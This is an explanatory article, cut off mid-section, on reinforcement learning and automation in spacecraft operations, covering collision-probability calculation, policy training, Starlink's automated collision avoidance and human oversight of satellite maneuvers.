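# Reinforcement learning in spacecraft operations: orbital traffic, learned control and human oversight

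## How satellites are operated and what a learned policy is

Spacecraft operations is the work people and software do after launch to monitor a satellite's health, point it, move it and decide what it should do next. Software has done some of this work for decades. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a newer way to produce such software. Engineers train a decision rule by trial and error, usually in simulation, to maximize a numerical reward. The trained rule, called a learned policy, is usually a small neural network that takes the spacecraft's observations as input and outputs an action.

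Researchers have tried learned policies on several of the decisions operators make, such as when to avoid debris, which images to take and how to turn the spacecraft. A few of these policies have flown. But the busiest automation in orbit is the system that steers SpaceX's Starlink satellites away from other objects, and SpaceX has never publicly described it as learned. Evidence that satellites need automation is therefore not necessarily evidence that they need RL.

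### One satellite's day

Landsat 9 is an American satellite that images the Earth's land surface. According to NASA, a mission operations center at the Goddard Space Flight Center picks the scenes for each day, schedules the instrument, commands the spacecraft and monitors its health. The US Geological Survey (USGS) says its flight team for the Landsat satellites writes "command loads", which are sets of instructions for the spacecraft, and uploads new ones about twice a week. LASP's *Flight Operations*, a page from a University of Colorado laboratory that flies spacecraft, lists some mundane instructions, such as switching an instrument on or off, tilting the solar panels and pointing an instrument in some direction.

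Many of these commands carry a time. The satellite stores them and executes each one when its clock gets there, often with nobody listening.

Satellites in low orbit have to be operated this way because they are out of reach for most of the day. USGS explains that a ground station can communicate with Landsat only while the satellite is in the station's view. Each of these periods, called a pass, is short. An operator on a USGS podcast put one Landsat 9 pass at about 13 minutes. In EUMETSAT's *Taking care of a satellite* (2020), an engineer for Europe's Sentinel-3 satellites says his team sees them for roughly 10 minutes in every 100. Some missions get much less contact. Mladenov (2020), an engineer at the European Space Agency, described four passes a day of seven minutes each, or about 2% of the day. He compared the job to running a computer system, except that the machine is in space,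 has no debugging console and does not survive a hardware failure.

During a pass, the satellite sends down telemetry: sensor values, the state of its registers, warnings and log entries. Ground software checks the readings and raises an alarm when one falls outside its limits. Much of this is already automatic. The ground system in Mladenov's talk runs whole procedures from a schedule, sending commands, checking the telemetry that comes back and e-mailing reports to the staff.

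Operators can't immediately know when something goes wrong between passes, so satellites carry stored rules for responding to their own measurements. The last resort is safe mode, in which the satellite turns its solar panels toward the Sun, shuts down nonessential systems and tries to contact the ground. Safe mode usually saves the spacecraft, but it stops the mission until somebody works out what went wrong. Much of the interest in smarter onboard software comes from operators wanting a less drastic response.

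Commercial operators have taken automation further. *A Day in the Life of a SatOps Engineer*, Capella Space's account of its own product, describes six satellites with dozens of images and ground contacts a day, operated "fully hands-off" in all normal cases and many abnormal ones. Hands-off operation does not require learning, since a good schedule and set of rules can handle much of the work.

### Three layers of decision

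"The satellite decided" can mean very different things, because several steps separate a person's intention from a moving part. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe these steps in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. An operator states what the mission needs, and a planner turns that into tasks. Other software turns the tasks into waypoints and then into positions or orientations. A low-level controller turns those into thrust or wheel speeds. These steps can be grouped into three layers.

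The top layer determines what the satellite does, such as taking a picture, sending data down or charging its battery, which operators call tasking. The middle layer determines where to go or where to point, with outputs like "aim the camera in this direction" or "move to this orbit". The bottom layer drives the actuators: the thrusters, the magnetic coils that push against the Earth's field, and the reaction wheels, which are flywheels that turn the spacecraft one way by spinning the other way.

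A policy can run any of these layers while conventional software runs the rest. Hobbs and colleagues describe the University of Würzburg's flight experiment, in which a neural network on the bottom layer commanded the wheels and coils. Their own test satellite carried a network on the middle layer, which chose pointing directions while an ordinary controller turned the satellite. Policies that schedule images run on the top layer. Collision avoidance involves two layers, because it requires first deciding whether to move and then choosing the size, direction and timing of the burn.

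The layer also affects how serious a mistake can be. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that early experiments concentrated on attitude control (turning the spacecraft and holding its orientation) because it is simpler to train, with three degrees of freedom instead of six, and safer to test. A satellite that points the wrong way may lose power or radio contact for a while, which is usually recoverable, but a burn in the wrong direction can put it in the path of another object.

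### Conjunctions and the probability of collision

A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. To find conjunctions, the US military keeps a catalog of objects it tracks with radars and telescopes, down to about 10 cm across in low orbit. Operators add ephemerides, which are tables of their satellites' predicted positions over the coming days, including planned maneuvers. According to NASA's handbook of collision-avoidance practice (2026), software then moves an imaginary ellipsoid along the protected satellite's predicted path and flags any object whose path enters it. US Space Command runs this screening about every eight hours.

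The ellipsoid is much larger than the satellite, so most objects that enter it are harmless. The operator, or someone working for the operator, must then estimate the probability of collision, Pc. *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment* (Newman, 2025) lists three inputs, all of which are themselves estimates: the combined size of the two objects, their positions and velocities at closest approach, and the uncertainty in those positions and velocities.

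NASA's *Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) sets out the standard method. Subtract one predicted position from the other to get the miss distance. Add the two position uncertainties together and assign the total to one of the objects, which turns it into a cloud of places where it might be. Draw a sphere around each object, merge the two spheres into one and assign that to the other object. The radius of the merged sphere is the hard-body radius. Since the objects usually pass each other at more than 10 km per second, the encounter is over almost at once and both paths are close to straight lines, so the sphere sweeps out a straight tube. Looking down the tube, one sees a disc against a flat cloud, and Pc is the share of the cloud that falls inside the disc:

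Pc = 1/√det(2πC) × ∬ exp(−rᵀC⁻¹r / 2) dx dy, integrated over the disc,

where r is the position in that plane and C (the covariance) describes the size and shape of the cloud. If the cloud is round, with standard deviation σ, and the disc is small beside it, the integral comes down to something one can do on a calculator:

Pc ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²),

with R the hard-body radius and d the miss distance.

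In an invented encounter, the predicted miss distance is 400 m, the uncertainty is 200 m and the hard-body radius is 10 m. The first factor is 100/80,000, or 0.00125, and the second is exp(−2), about 0.135. Their product, Pc, is about 0.00017, or roughly 1 in 5,900. The table shows how Pc changes when one or two of the inputs change.

| Case | Miss distance | Uncertainty (σ) | Hard-body radius | Pc |
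|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 400 m | 200 m | 10 m | 1 in 5,900 |
| Smaller assumed size | 400 m | 200 m | 5 m | 1 in 24,000 |
| Better tracking, same miss | 400 m | 100 m | 10 m | 1 in 600,000 |
| Better tracking, closer miss | 100 m | 100 m | 10 m | 1 in 330 |
| Very poor tracking | 400 m | 2,000 m | 10 m | 1 in 82,000 |

NASA recommends acting when Pc exceeds 1 in 10,000, and much of the industry uses the same threshold. The starting estimate is above it. Halving the assumed radius brings the same encounter below the threshold, because Pc varies with the square of the combined size. Size assumptions also vary in practice. The size of a piece of debris is often a guess from its radar echo, and Newman reports that the US military assigns default sizes by type of object (5 m for a payload, 3 m for a rocket body, 1 m for debris), while NASA uses the known dimensions of its own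 spacecraft. The two organizations can therefore give different Pc values for the same conjunction without either making an error.

The third and fourth rows show how new tracking changes Pc. Each new set of radar or telescope measurements shrinks the cloud and moves its center. Usually the disc ends up outside the smaller cloud and Pc falls sharply, which is why, according to NASA, most conjunctions drop to a low risk before closest approach. Occasionally the cloud shrinks around the disc instead and Pc rises sharply, and nobody can tell in advance which will happen.

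In the last row, tracking is so poor and the cloud so spread out that hardly any of it lies inside the disc, so Pc is low because nobody knows where the object is. Hejduk, Snow and Newman warn in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that such a low Pc can give a false sense of safety. In the invented encounter, if the predicted miss stays at 400 m while tracking improves, Pc rises until σ is around 280 m and then falls. A rising Pc may therefore mean only that the data are getting better. The method's assumptions also sometimes fail, for instance when two satellites drift alongside each other for a long time instead of passing quickly.

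The operator therefore has to decide when to burn. An early burn can be smaller than a late one, but waiting leaves a fair chance that new tracking will make the burn unnecessary. NASA says there is "no clear rubric" for the choice and that factors such as staffing often decide it. A burn can also create new conjunctions, so the operator should have the new path screened before flying it. The decision looks suited to RL because it repeats, the information changes, and the consequences of a choice appear later.

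### Training a policy

Herrmann and Schaub (2023), in *A comparative analysis of reinforcement learning algorithms for earth-observing satellite scheduling*, use a simple scheduling problem. A simulated satellite points straight down and passes over 50 targets, each of which needs one of two cameras. Every few minutes it must choose what to do next.

The policy's input, called the state, includes the satellite's position and velocity relative to the next target, its pointing error, the speed of its reaction wheels, its battery level, whether it is in the Earth's shadow and which camera the target requires. The policy then selects one of four actions: charge the battery, slow the wheels with the thrusters, take an image with camera A or take one with camera B.

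The reward is a number given for each step. A well-pointed image with the right camera earns up to 1/50, so a perfect run over all the targets earns 1. If the battery runs flat or the wheels exceed their maximum speed, the satellite has failed and receives a penalty, and every other step earns zero.

Charging therefore earns no immediate reward. A policy trained only for immediate reward would photograph every target until the battery died. RL instead aims to maximize the total reward over a whole run, called an episode, which here lasts 45 or 90 decisions. Over many episodes, the policy learns to charge before a long stretch of shadow because this leads to higher totals, even though no engineer programmed that rule. Training is not guaranteed to produce this behavior in every situation. Herrmann and Schaub point out that penalizing a policy for breaking a safety limit does not ensure that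 it will always stay within the limit, so some researchers add a shield, a separate mechanism that removes unsafe choices.

Herrmann and Schaub found that proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the most popular training algorithm in the spacecraft guidance and control work they surveyed, which they attributed to its stability and ease of use. PPO runs the current policy through a batch of episodes and compares the outcome of each action with what was expected from that state. It then adjusts the network to make better-than-expected actions more likely and worse-than-expected ones less likely, and repeats the process with the adjusted policy.

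The "proximal" in PPO means that each update is meant to keep the new policy close to the old one, which limits how far a run of lucky episodes can move it in a bad direction. PPO divides the new probability of an action by the old one and removes the incentive to move that ratio beyond a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. If the old policy chose to charge 30% of the time in some state and charging went well, the update gains nothing by raising that probability above 36%. The policy can still go higher, but it needs new episodes that support the change.

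Training takes thousands to millions of simulations on powerful computers on the ground, but running the finished policy takes very little computation. Hobbs and colleagues describe typical networks as having two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes each, small enough for a spacecraft's processor. The trained network is also usually static, which means the same observation always produces the same action.

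The policies flown so far did their learning before they reached orbit, although the word "learning" may suggest that they change their behavior in flight. Hobbs and colleagues describe the current approach as training only on the ground and running the result on board, and they treat learning in orbit as a possibility for later. Engineers can therefore test the exact network that will fly, but it will not adapt if a wheel wears out unless its training covered worn wheels or somebody uploads a new version.

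A static network can still be unpredictable. Engineers cannot test it in every possible state, and methods for mathematically proving how a neural network behaves still work only for small problems over short periods.

The other weakness is the simulator. A policy learns whatever earns reward in the simulated world, and if that world has perfect sensors and frictionless wheels, the policy may depend on them. Engineers call the difference between simulator and spacecraft the simulation-to-reality gap. A more realistic simulator would narrow the gap, but it would also be slower, and training needs many runs. One compromise is to train first on textbook physics and then refine the policy on a more detailed model. In ground robotics, a team can also let the robot fail, find out what the simulator left out and train again. This approach is poorly suited to satellites because nobody can retrieve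 one after it fails.

### Rules, planners and learned policies

Most automation in orbit uses older methods than learned policies. To see the difference, suppose an imaging satellite's battery is at 35% and a target is coming up.

A rule-based system follows fixed rules, such as "charge when the battery is below 40%". An engineer chose the threshold, anyone can read it, and a test team can check what happens on either side of it. But because the rule is rigid, a satellite below 40% skips a valuable target even when sunlight is two minutes away, and the threshold may be quite wrong once the battery has aged.

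A planner works from a model of the satellite and a list of goals. It searches through possible schedules for the next few hours and might find that it is safe to take the image now and charge straight afterwards. NASA has flown such systems since the Remote Agent on its Deep Space One probe. NASA's ASPEN software builds plans on the ground, and a companion tool, CASPER, repairs them on board. The Earth Observing-1 mission used both. People sometimes prefer RL because planners can need a lot of computing power, but CASPER's record suggests that at least some replanning can be done on board.

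The search for a learned policy happens during training. In flight, the satellite only has to evaluate the network, which takes milliseconds to seconds according to figures Herrmann and Schaub cite. The policy may well choose the same actions as a planner, but it provides no readable rule or schedule to inspect. The need for a satellite to act by itself is an argument for all three families, so the case for a policy over a planner has to rest on speed, or on problems too messy to model in a form a planner can search.

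### Who can say no

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must approve each action before it happens, while a human-on-the-loop system acts by itself under a person who supervises and can intervene. NASA describes the traditional way of moving a satellite as human-in-the-loop. People compute the maneuver, send the new predicted path out for screening and then command the burn. In its handbook, NASA describes this process as reliable over years of experience but not easy to scale to large constellations.

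For automated systems, it calls for the ability to pause or abort any planned maneuver on command from the ground. Without that ability, a person "on the loop" can watch a maneuver but can't stop it.

Ground passes complicate both arrangements. An operator may approve a command load on Monday that includes a burn on Wednesday, so a human in the loop may not be watching when the thrusters fire. A supervisor with 28 minutes of contact a day can veto only what the satellite, or the ground software planning for it, announces early enough. NASA's handbook recommends up to 16 hours between announcing a maneuver and making it, because a new plan can just miss one screening and have to wait for the next. Sentinel-3, with a contact every 100 minutes, would have about nine chances to receive a "stop" command in that time.

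Relay satellites can close the gap by providing full-time coverage, according to NASA's survey of ground systems for small satellites, although the current relays in low orbit carry no more than 9.6 kilobits per second. That is far too slow for sending down images but more than enough for an abort command. With or without relays, nobody has time to approve each decision on the bottom layer, where a controller adjusts its wheels many times a minute. A person can set the limits beforehand or switch the controller off, but anything faster has to come from runtime assurance, which is separate software or hardware that checks the controller's commands as it issues them.

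## Starlink's automated collision avoidance

NASA says a conventional avoidance maneuver can take several days to plan and carry out. At the European Space Agency (ESA), several teams typically start planning a maneuver when the probability of collision (Pc) exceeds 1 in 10,000, according to Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026). This process works while maneuvers are rare, but SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which provide internet access from low orbit, now make more than a thousand a day and rely on software to decide when to maneuver.

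### A crowded low orbit

About 16,000 working satellites were in orbit in mid-2026, up from around 10,000 in 2024 (Pultarova, 2026, *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*). Starlink grew from about 6,000 satellites to more than 10,000 over the same period, roughly two-thirds of the increase. The public catalog Celestrak listed 11,110 Starlink satellites on October 7, 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause*.

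Starlink satellites share their orbits with dead satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments. By August 2026 the US military's catalog of tracked objects had reached number 69,999, according to the spaceflight newsletter Jonathan's Space Report (2026). The numbering then skipped to 100,000 because the numbers in between serve as temporary labels for unidentified objects. The catalog never reuses a number, so it has listed roughly 70,000 objects in total, including the many that have since burned up in the atmosphere.

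Conjunction warnings have grown faster than the number of satellites. *Collision avoidance*, a page from the German space agency DLR, reports that the military unit that screens for conjunctions was producing about 600,000 messages a day in 2023, three times the rate of 2020. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each message would need almost 1,700 hours to get through one day's total. Software therefore already sorts the messages, and DLR says most operators' tools also calculate the risk and a suitable burn. The go/no-go decision still tends to need an analyst.

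Much more traffic may be coming. SpaceX has applied for permission to expand Starlink to 100,000 satellites. It also plans up to a million satellites for Starmind, a constellation for AI computing in orbit. Amazon is deploying a network of several thousand satellites, and two Chinese constellations are under way, including Qianfan, or Thousand Sails, which Pultarova expects to occupy regions similar to Starlink's. Companies may never build all of these satellites, but even a fraction of them would increase traffic substantially.

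Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that doubling the satellites in an orbital shell, a band of similar altitudes, roughly quadruples the number of pairs to monitor. With n satellites there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 satellites make about 50 million pairs and 20,000 make about 200 million. The pair count overstates the work for a single constellation, because one operator can space its own satellites to keep them apart. The growth in pairs is more worrying when several operators use the same shell and nobody controls the spacing.

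### What the maneuver counts measure

SpaceX reports its avoidance maneuvers to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) every six months, under commitments it made when it obtained its licenses. The table combines the latest filing, SpaceX (2026), with earlier totals from Pultarova, Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) and Space.com's *SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months* (2024).

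| Six months to | Avoidance maneuvers | Threshold, where reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 25,299 | 1 in 100,000 |
| May 2024 | nearly 50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| November 2024 | 50,666 | – |
| May 2025 | 144,404 | lowered again |
| November 2025 | 148,696 | – |
| May 2026 | 207,152 | 3 in 10,000,000 |

The total is eight times what it was three years earlier. It grew faster than traffic because SpaceX repeatedly lowered the Pc at which a satellite moves, so encounters it would once have ignored now lead to burns.

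Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics who follows Starlink's filings, estimated that under the old threshold the constellation would have made about 25,000 maneuvers in the six months to May 2024, the same as before. On his estimate, the tenfold cut in the threshold accounts for nearly all of the first doubling in maneuvers. He was surprised that the count would otherwise have stayed flat while the constellation was growing.

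The next jump, from 50,666 to 144,404, is harder to interpret. SpaceX lowered its threshold again in that period, and de Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, warned that this made it difficult to draw conclusions about the orbital environment. The threshold fell by only about a factor of three, from 1 in a million to 3 in 10 million, yet the count almost tripled. If Lewis's reading of the earlier cut is right, this one should have had a smaller effect, so something else probably contributed. SpaceX also now moves satellites based on miss distance, regardless of the Pc, and did not report in its filing how many burns result from that rule.

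The count rose by 39% between the last two periods. During 2026 SpaceX was also lowering satellites from about 550 km to 480 km, a plan that Reuters' *Starlink to Lower Satellite Orbits for Safety* (2026) described in January. Descending satellites pass through other operators' altitudes, which may have added encounters that will stop once the move is over. The lower orbits could also have fewer encounters. The totals are therefore a rather poor measure of how dangerous low orbit has become, though they are a good measure of how many decisions the system makes.

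In the latest period, SpaceX's first-generation (Gen 1) satellites made 65,137 maneuvers and its second-generation (Gen 2) satellites made 142,015. SpaceX calculates that this is about 36 maneuvers per year for each Gen 1 satellite and 46 for each Gen 2 satellite. On average, a satellite therefore maneuvers to avoid another object every eight to ten days.

A few objects cause a disproportionate share of the maneuvers. SpaceX lists the ten that its satellites avoided most often, all of them satellites rather than debris, and together they account for 13,541 maneuvers, or 6.5% of the total. Starlink satellites maneuvered 1,809 times, about ten times a day, to avoid the first on the list, a Chinese satellite named Tiantie Keji that crosses a crowded shell.

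In October 2026, Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president for Starlink, told a congress in Turkey that Starlink makes about a thousand maneuvers a day, according to UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after Starlink close approaches*. This is the newest figure, but it is too round to show whether the rate has changed since May.

### Thirty minutes each

The 207,152 maneuvers in the six months (182 days) to May 2026 average about 1,140 a day, or one every 76 seconds. If a person had to approve each one and took 30 minutes to check the tracking data and the proposed burn, the reviews would need about 570 person-hours a day. That is 71 eight-hour shifts, or a staff of about 100 people working five days a week. The 30 minutes is an assumption, and a low one given that conventional planning can take days.

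SpaceX could hire 100 people to review burns, but their approval probably wouldn't mean much. An analyst who reviewed 16 burns per shift for 220 shifts a year would review 3,520 a year. If each encounter had a 3-in-10-million chance of ending in a collision, the analyst would approve a burn that prevented one about once in 950 years. Even if the chance were 1 in 10,000 for every encounter, this would happen only about once in three years. People do not stay alert for long under those conditions, and an analyst who always presses "approve" delays the burns without adding much judgment.

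The workload also results partly from automation. In the six months to May 2023, at the old threshold of 1 in 100,000, Starlink made about 139 maneuvers a day. Reviewing each one for 30 minutes would take 70 person-hours a day, which nine people could cover. SpaceX can react to much smaller risks because each extra maneuver uses some fuel but no staff time. An operator that had to review every burn would have a good reason to choose a higher threshold. So although people can't review every maneuver at Starlink's current pace, they might be able to do so for a constellation of the same size with a higher threshold.

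Short warning can be a bigger obstacle than limited staff time. Tesla Mag recounts two encounters that SpaceX made public in October 2026. In one, on October 1, 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass another satellite at about 9 km. Four and a half hours before the pass, the other satellite maneuvered, cutting the predicted distance to 57 m. SpaceX's tracking detected the change in under an hour, and the Starlink satellite moved to increase the distance to 1 km.

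When SpaceX announced its tracking system, it described a late avoidance maneuver that might have failed if "the reaction required human approval", according to ISS Tracker's *SpaceX unveils space traffic management system*. This is plausible if the analyst had a queue of other cases or no link to the satellite. But more than three hours remained in the October 2025 encounter, so one person on duty with a working link might have approved the maneuver in time.

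In the second encounter, in August 2026, the updated warning arrived 30 minutes before closest approach, too late even for an automatic burn. The satellite turned its body and solar panels edge-on to present the smallest possible target, and the two spacecraft passed 134 m apart. Automating the decision saves minutes or hours, but this delay arose earlier, because the other operator had not announced its maneuver.

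### A threshold 300 times stricter

SpaceX now moves a satellite when the probability of collision (Pc) exceeds 3 in 10 million. The common threshold of 1 in 10,000 is about 333 times higher. An operator with a handful of satellites might accept a 1-in-20,000 risk, since it may face only a few such encounters a year. Starlink has far more satellites and encounters, so small risks add up across its fleet.

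The expected number of collisions over many encounters is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose Starlink had ignored 207,152 encounters that were all just below the common threshold:

207,152 × 1/10,000 ≈ 21 expected collisions in six months.

If the same number of ignored encounters were just below SpaceX's threshold instead, the result would be:

207,152 × 3/10,000,000 ≈ 0.06.

The first figure is an upper limit, since many of the encounters that now trigger burns must have a Pc far below 1 in 10,000. The number of collisions at the common threshold would probably have been much lower than 21, but even one or two would be disastrous in a busy shell. The second figure does not measure Starlink's actual risk either. SpaceX does not publish how many encounters fall below its threshold, and there may be far more than 207,152 of them.

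A maneuver also leaves some risk of collision, which Lewis told Pultarova is about one in a million. He expects Starlink to pass a million maneuvers in total as early as June 2027, and to make more than a million every year by 2030. If the risks are independent, a million maneuvers at that level give one expected collision and about a 63% chance of at least one. Lewis's figure may be too high, since SpaceX now orders a maneuver when the risk is as low as 3 in 10 million. If that much risk remained after each maneuver, the expected number of collisions would be 0.3 and the chance of at least one about 26%. Lewis thinks a working Starlink satellite will eventually be involved in a collision despite the maneuvers.

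These sums assume that Pc is an accurate frequency. Sgobba doubts that it is, because air drag changes with space weather in ways that nobody can yet predict well. He says satellites are often "dodging ghosts" and shortening their lives by burning fuel. He is right that almost all the burns are unnecessary in hindsight, but this would be true under any sensible threshold. At a Pc of exactly 1 in 10,000, 9,999 burns out of 10,000 avoid something that would have missed anyway. The burns are justified if preventing the few real collisions is worth the fuel and satellite lifetime that all of them use up.

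Besides using fuel, a burn can interrupt the satellite's service and require new coordination with other operators, according to Mediasat's summary of an article in *The Space Review*. SpaceX calls the cost of its maneuvers considerable but gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the threshold of 3 in 10 million is a good balance or simply a cautious one.

### From warning to burn

Engineers at NASA, SpaceX and other organizations give the most detailed public account of the system in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023). They describe roughly this sequence.

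1. **Navigation.** The satellite works out its position and where it is heading. In its working orbit, it has to stay inside a small box relative to the rest of the constellation. On the way up or down, it follows a trajectory uploaded from the ground.
2. **Publication.** The satellite sends its position down, and ground software produces an ephemeris, with uncertainties. SpaceX uploads this to Space-Track.org, the site through which the US military exchanges orbital data with operators.
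3. **Screening.** After each of its eight-hourly screenings, the military sends back conjunction data messages, which give the predicted positions of both objects at closest approach, with their uncertainties. SpaceX uploads these to the satellite.
4. **Planning.** About every ten minutes, the onboard software recalculates the satellite's path for the next 48 hours. It plans a burn if the satellite is about to leave its box, then checks the resulting path against the messages. If a conjunction is too risky, it changes the path and checks again until it finds one that meets the safety standard.
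5. **Locking.** Ordinary planning can change only burns more than 12 hours away, or three hours for a satellite that is climbing or descending. Closer than that, only the collision-avoidance software can change the plan.
6. **Burn.** The satellite sends the details of its plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity. It usually fires its thrusters within about five hours of settling the plan, or about one hour if it is climbing or descending.

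SpaceX has the military search an unusually large volume around each satellite during screening, which Hejduk and colleagues call a "clever stratagem". The search produces many messages about objects that pose no danger to the satellite's current path, but the software can use them to check whether a new path would be safe without asking the ground for another screening. The messages don't fully cover nearby traffic, however, and a burn sometimes creates a new collision risk more than 12 hours ahead. The system handles this by maneuvering again.

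SpaceX has since added faster sources of data. It updates its ephemerides hourly, and its Stargaze system watches passing objects with more than 31,000 star trackers, the cameras satellites navigate by. According to Tesla Mag, a related service calculates conjunction risks in under a minute and is free to other operators. Stargaze has not entirely replaced the military's messages, since SpaceX attributed three missed maneuvers in its 2026 filing to an outage of Space-Track.org.

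These three are among 22 listed events in the six months to May 2026 in which a maneuver failed to bring the risk down to SpaceX's target. That is about one for every 9,400 maneuvers. SpaceX assessed the causes itself.

| Cause | Events |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
| Newly launched objects without adequate screening or predictions | 5 |
| Space-Track.org outage delayed the message | 3 |
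| Other satellite maneuvered, with a poor ephemeris or none | 2 |

Five of the radar cases involved the same object, a spacecraft with long booms in an eccentric orbit. In all 22 events, the problem was that good data came late or not at all. SpaceX attributes none of them to its decision software. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and the list includes only encounters that someone detected. If the list is accurate, better tracking would have helped much more than better choices of burn.

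### Who approves a burn

In the published sequence for routine maneuvers, the satellite chooses a path and then informs the ground, with no step for human approval. People write the software, set the threshold and decide where each satellite should go beforehand. They also coordinate with other operators.

SpaceX supplements Starlink's automatic system with extra precautions around crewed space stations. Engineers design Starlink trajectories to stay well away from the stations, and an operations team monitors possible conjunctions and reacts to them, according to SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations*.

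For ordinary burns, the arrangement is human-on-the-loop at most. The roughly five hours between plan and burn would give a supervisor time to object, if the plan reached the ground promptly and the satellite would accept a command to cancel. These public accounts don't establish whether anyone at SpaceX watches routine burns or how often a person has stopped one. NASA asks for automated systems to have an abort command, but that request isn't evidence of how Starlink's works in practice.

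Hejduk and colleagues think this discussion is confused by the word "autonomous", which people usually apply to a satellite that plans its maneuvers on board. If the satellite and the ground are in constant contact, it hardly matters which computer does the calculation, because each has the other's information almost at once. Moving Starlink's software to a data center would not by itself put a person in charge.

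An article in *The Space Review* cautions that when one program receives a warning, calculates the probability of collision, compares it with a threshold and plans the burn, a risk estimate effectively becomes permission to change orbit. According to Mediasat, ESA proposes that autonomous systems separate assessing the situation, deciding what to do and having the authority to do it. Operators could approve small, reversible corrections in advance within set limits, while large orbit changes or burns near protected zones would need stricter conditions.

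Starlink's routine burns may already be close to the first category, because they are frequent and the satellite returns to its box afterwards. But SpaceX has not published a maximum burn size or a list of situations in which the software must wait for a person, so it is hard to say how well the system fits ESA's proposal.

SpaceX also hasn't disclosed how the software chooses among several safe paths, what miss distances trigger a burn, or how it weighs Stargaze's observations against the military's. *A Networking Perspective on Starlink’s Self-Driving LEO Mega-Constellation*, a set of research slides from 2023, shows how data flows between trackers, ground services and satellites, but describes the onboard maneuver system only as "proprietary".

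None of these sources shows a learned component. Hejduk and colleagues describe a fixed threshold that triggers a change of path and a planner that searches for an acceptable one. Nothing in the public description requires machine learning, although SpaceX could be using it without outsiders necessarily knowing. It could, for instance, help predict drag or suggest paths worth checking.

### Does scale require learning?

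Halliwell (2026) argues in *AI is ready to run spacecraft* that constellations are becoming too large for human teams to manage, that artificial intelligence will soon be able to help, and that the open question is whether the space industry will let it. He is a former technology chief of the satellite operator SES, so he knows the work. He is also a partner at a private equity firm that invests in space, so he may gain if the industry buys more automation. This is a reason to check his argument carefully, though not to dismiss it.

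Starlink's maneuver rate is strong evidence that human teams could not practically review every maneuver in a much larger constellation. At the current average of about 42 maneuvers per satellite per year, 100,000 satellites would make around 11,500 a day, or one every 7.5 seconds. Reviewing each one for 30 minutes would occupy about 1,000 full-time staff. Few people would argue for employing that many reviewers, and each burn would still have to wait for its review.

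The case for artificial intelligence is much weaker than the case for automation. The description by Hejduk and colleagues suggests that fixed rules and an ordinary search already handle the load, and they should continue to do so as the fleet grows because each satellite does its own planning. For the people on the ground, the fleet produces a decision every 76 seconds, but each satellite needs to dodge only about once every nine days. Ten times as many satellites would bring ten times as many onboard computers. Each satellite may have to maneuver more often as orbits fill up, but its computer already rechecks its path every ten minutes and could handle many more maneuvers before reaching its limit.

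A better argument for learning would be that it could improve individual decisions. As Mediasat points out, the same Pc can justify different responses depending on how fresh the data are, whether the other object can move, how much fuel is left and how much time remains. A single threshold does not account for most of these factors. A learned policy could use them all and might identify burns that can safely wait, an approach researchers are testing in simulation. Engineers could also write more detailed rules or give the planner a better estimate of the resources each burn uses, so a learned policy would have to outperform those alternatives as well as a human team. SpaceX has not published the resources its burns use or the encounters it ignores, so nobody outside the company can say how many of the 207,152 maneuvers a better method would have avoided.

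Fixed rules have a more serious problem when the other satellite also maneuvers automatically. Hejduk and colleagues warn that two such constellations, each planning only hours ahead, could respond to the same conjunction by steering their satellites into each other. This could happen even if both systems worked as intended. A better policy on one side would not solve the problem if it still had no information about what the other side would do.

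## Encounters between operators when one side is automated

Debris cannot maneuver, so an operator can plan around its predicted path. When both objects are working satellites, each operator's best choice depends on what the other is about to do. In two well-documented encounters, in 2019 and 2021, people used e-mail and telephone to settle what each operator would do. Starlink's automatic avoidance was off both times when the other satellite moved.

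### Aeolus and Starlink 44

On September 2, 2019, ESA moved Aeolus, a satellite that measured winds from a very low orbit, to avoid a satellite it called Starlink 44. According to a chronology ESA published the next day (ESA, 2019), US tracking data had first pointed to the conjunction about a week before the maneuver. On Wednesday, August 28, as the probability of collision (Pc) rose, ESA contacted SpaceX, which replied within a day that it had no plan to act. On Thursday evening the Pc passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Engineers prepared a maneuver to raise Aeolus by 350 m and continued monitoring. On Sunday, with the Pc at about 1 in 1,000, they sent the commands, and Aeolus fired its thrusters on Monday morning, half an orbit before the predicted encounter.

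According to SpaceX's explanation, reported in The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*, the Pc was only 1 in 50,000 when the two teams first exchanged messages. It later rose, but "a bug in our on-call paging system" kept the Starlink operator from seeing ESA's further messages over a holiday weekend. SpaceX said it would otherwise have worked out with ESA which satellite should move. One news report claimed that SpaceX had "refused" to move, but neither account really supports this.

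The automatic system had no role because SpaceX was lowering this satellite to around 310 km as a propulsion test, and at the time it used automatic avoidance only in operational orbits. David Goldstein of SpaceX also said that ground controllers double-checked the satellites' decisions. The 2023 description of the system does not mention this step.

SpaceX told ESA early on that it would not move its Starlink satellite. ESA said this let it act safely, because it knew the satellite would stay on its predicted path. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, said nobody was at fault but called negotiation by e-mail "archaic". SpaceNews reported that in 2021 Rolf Densing, ESA's director of operations, recalled that coordination "did not work very well" but said SpaceX had been very cooperative since.

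### OneWeb and the automatic system

OneWeb, another satellite internet company, launched 36 satellites on March 25, 2021. Five days later, the US military warned that one of them, OneWeb-0178, would pass about 60 m from Starlink-1546 on April 3 while raising its orbit, with a 1.3% chance of collision.

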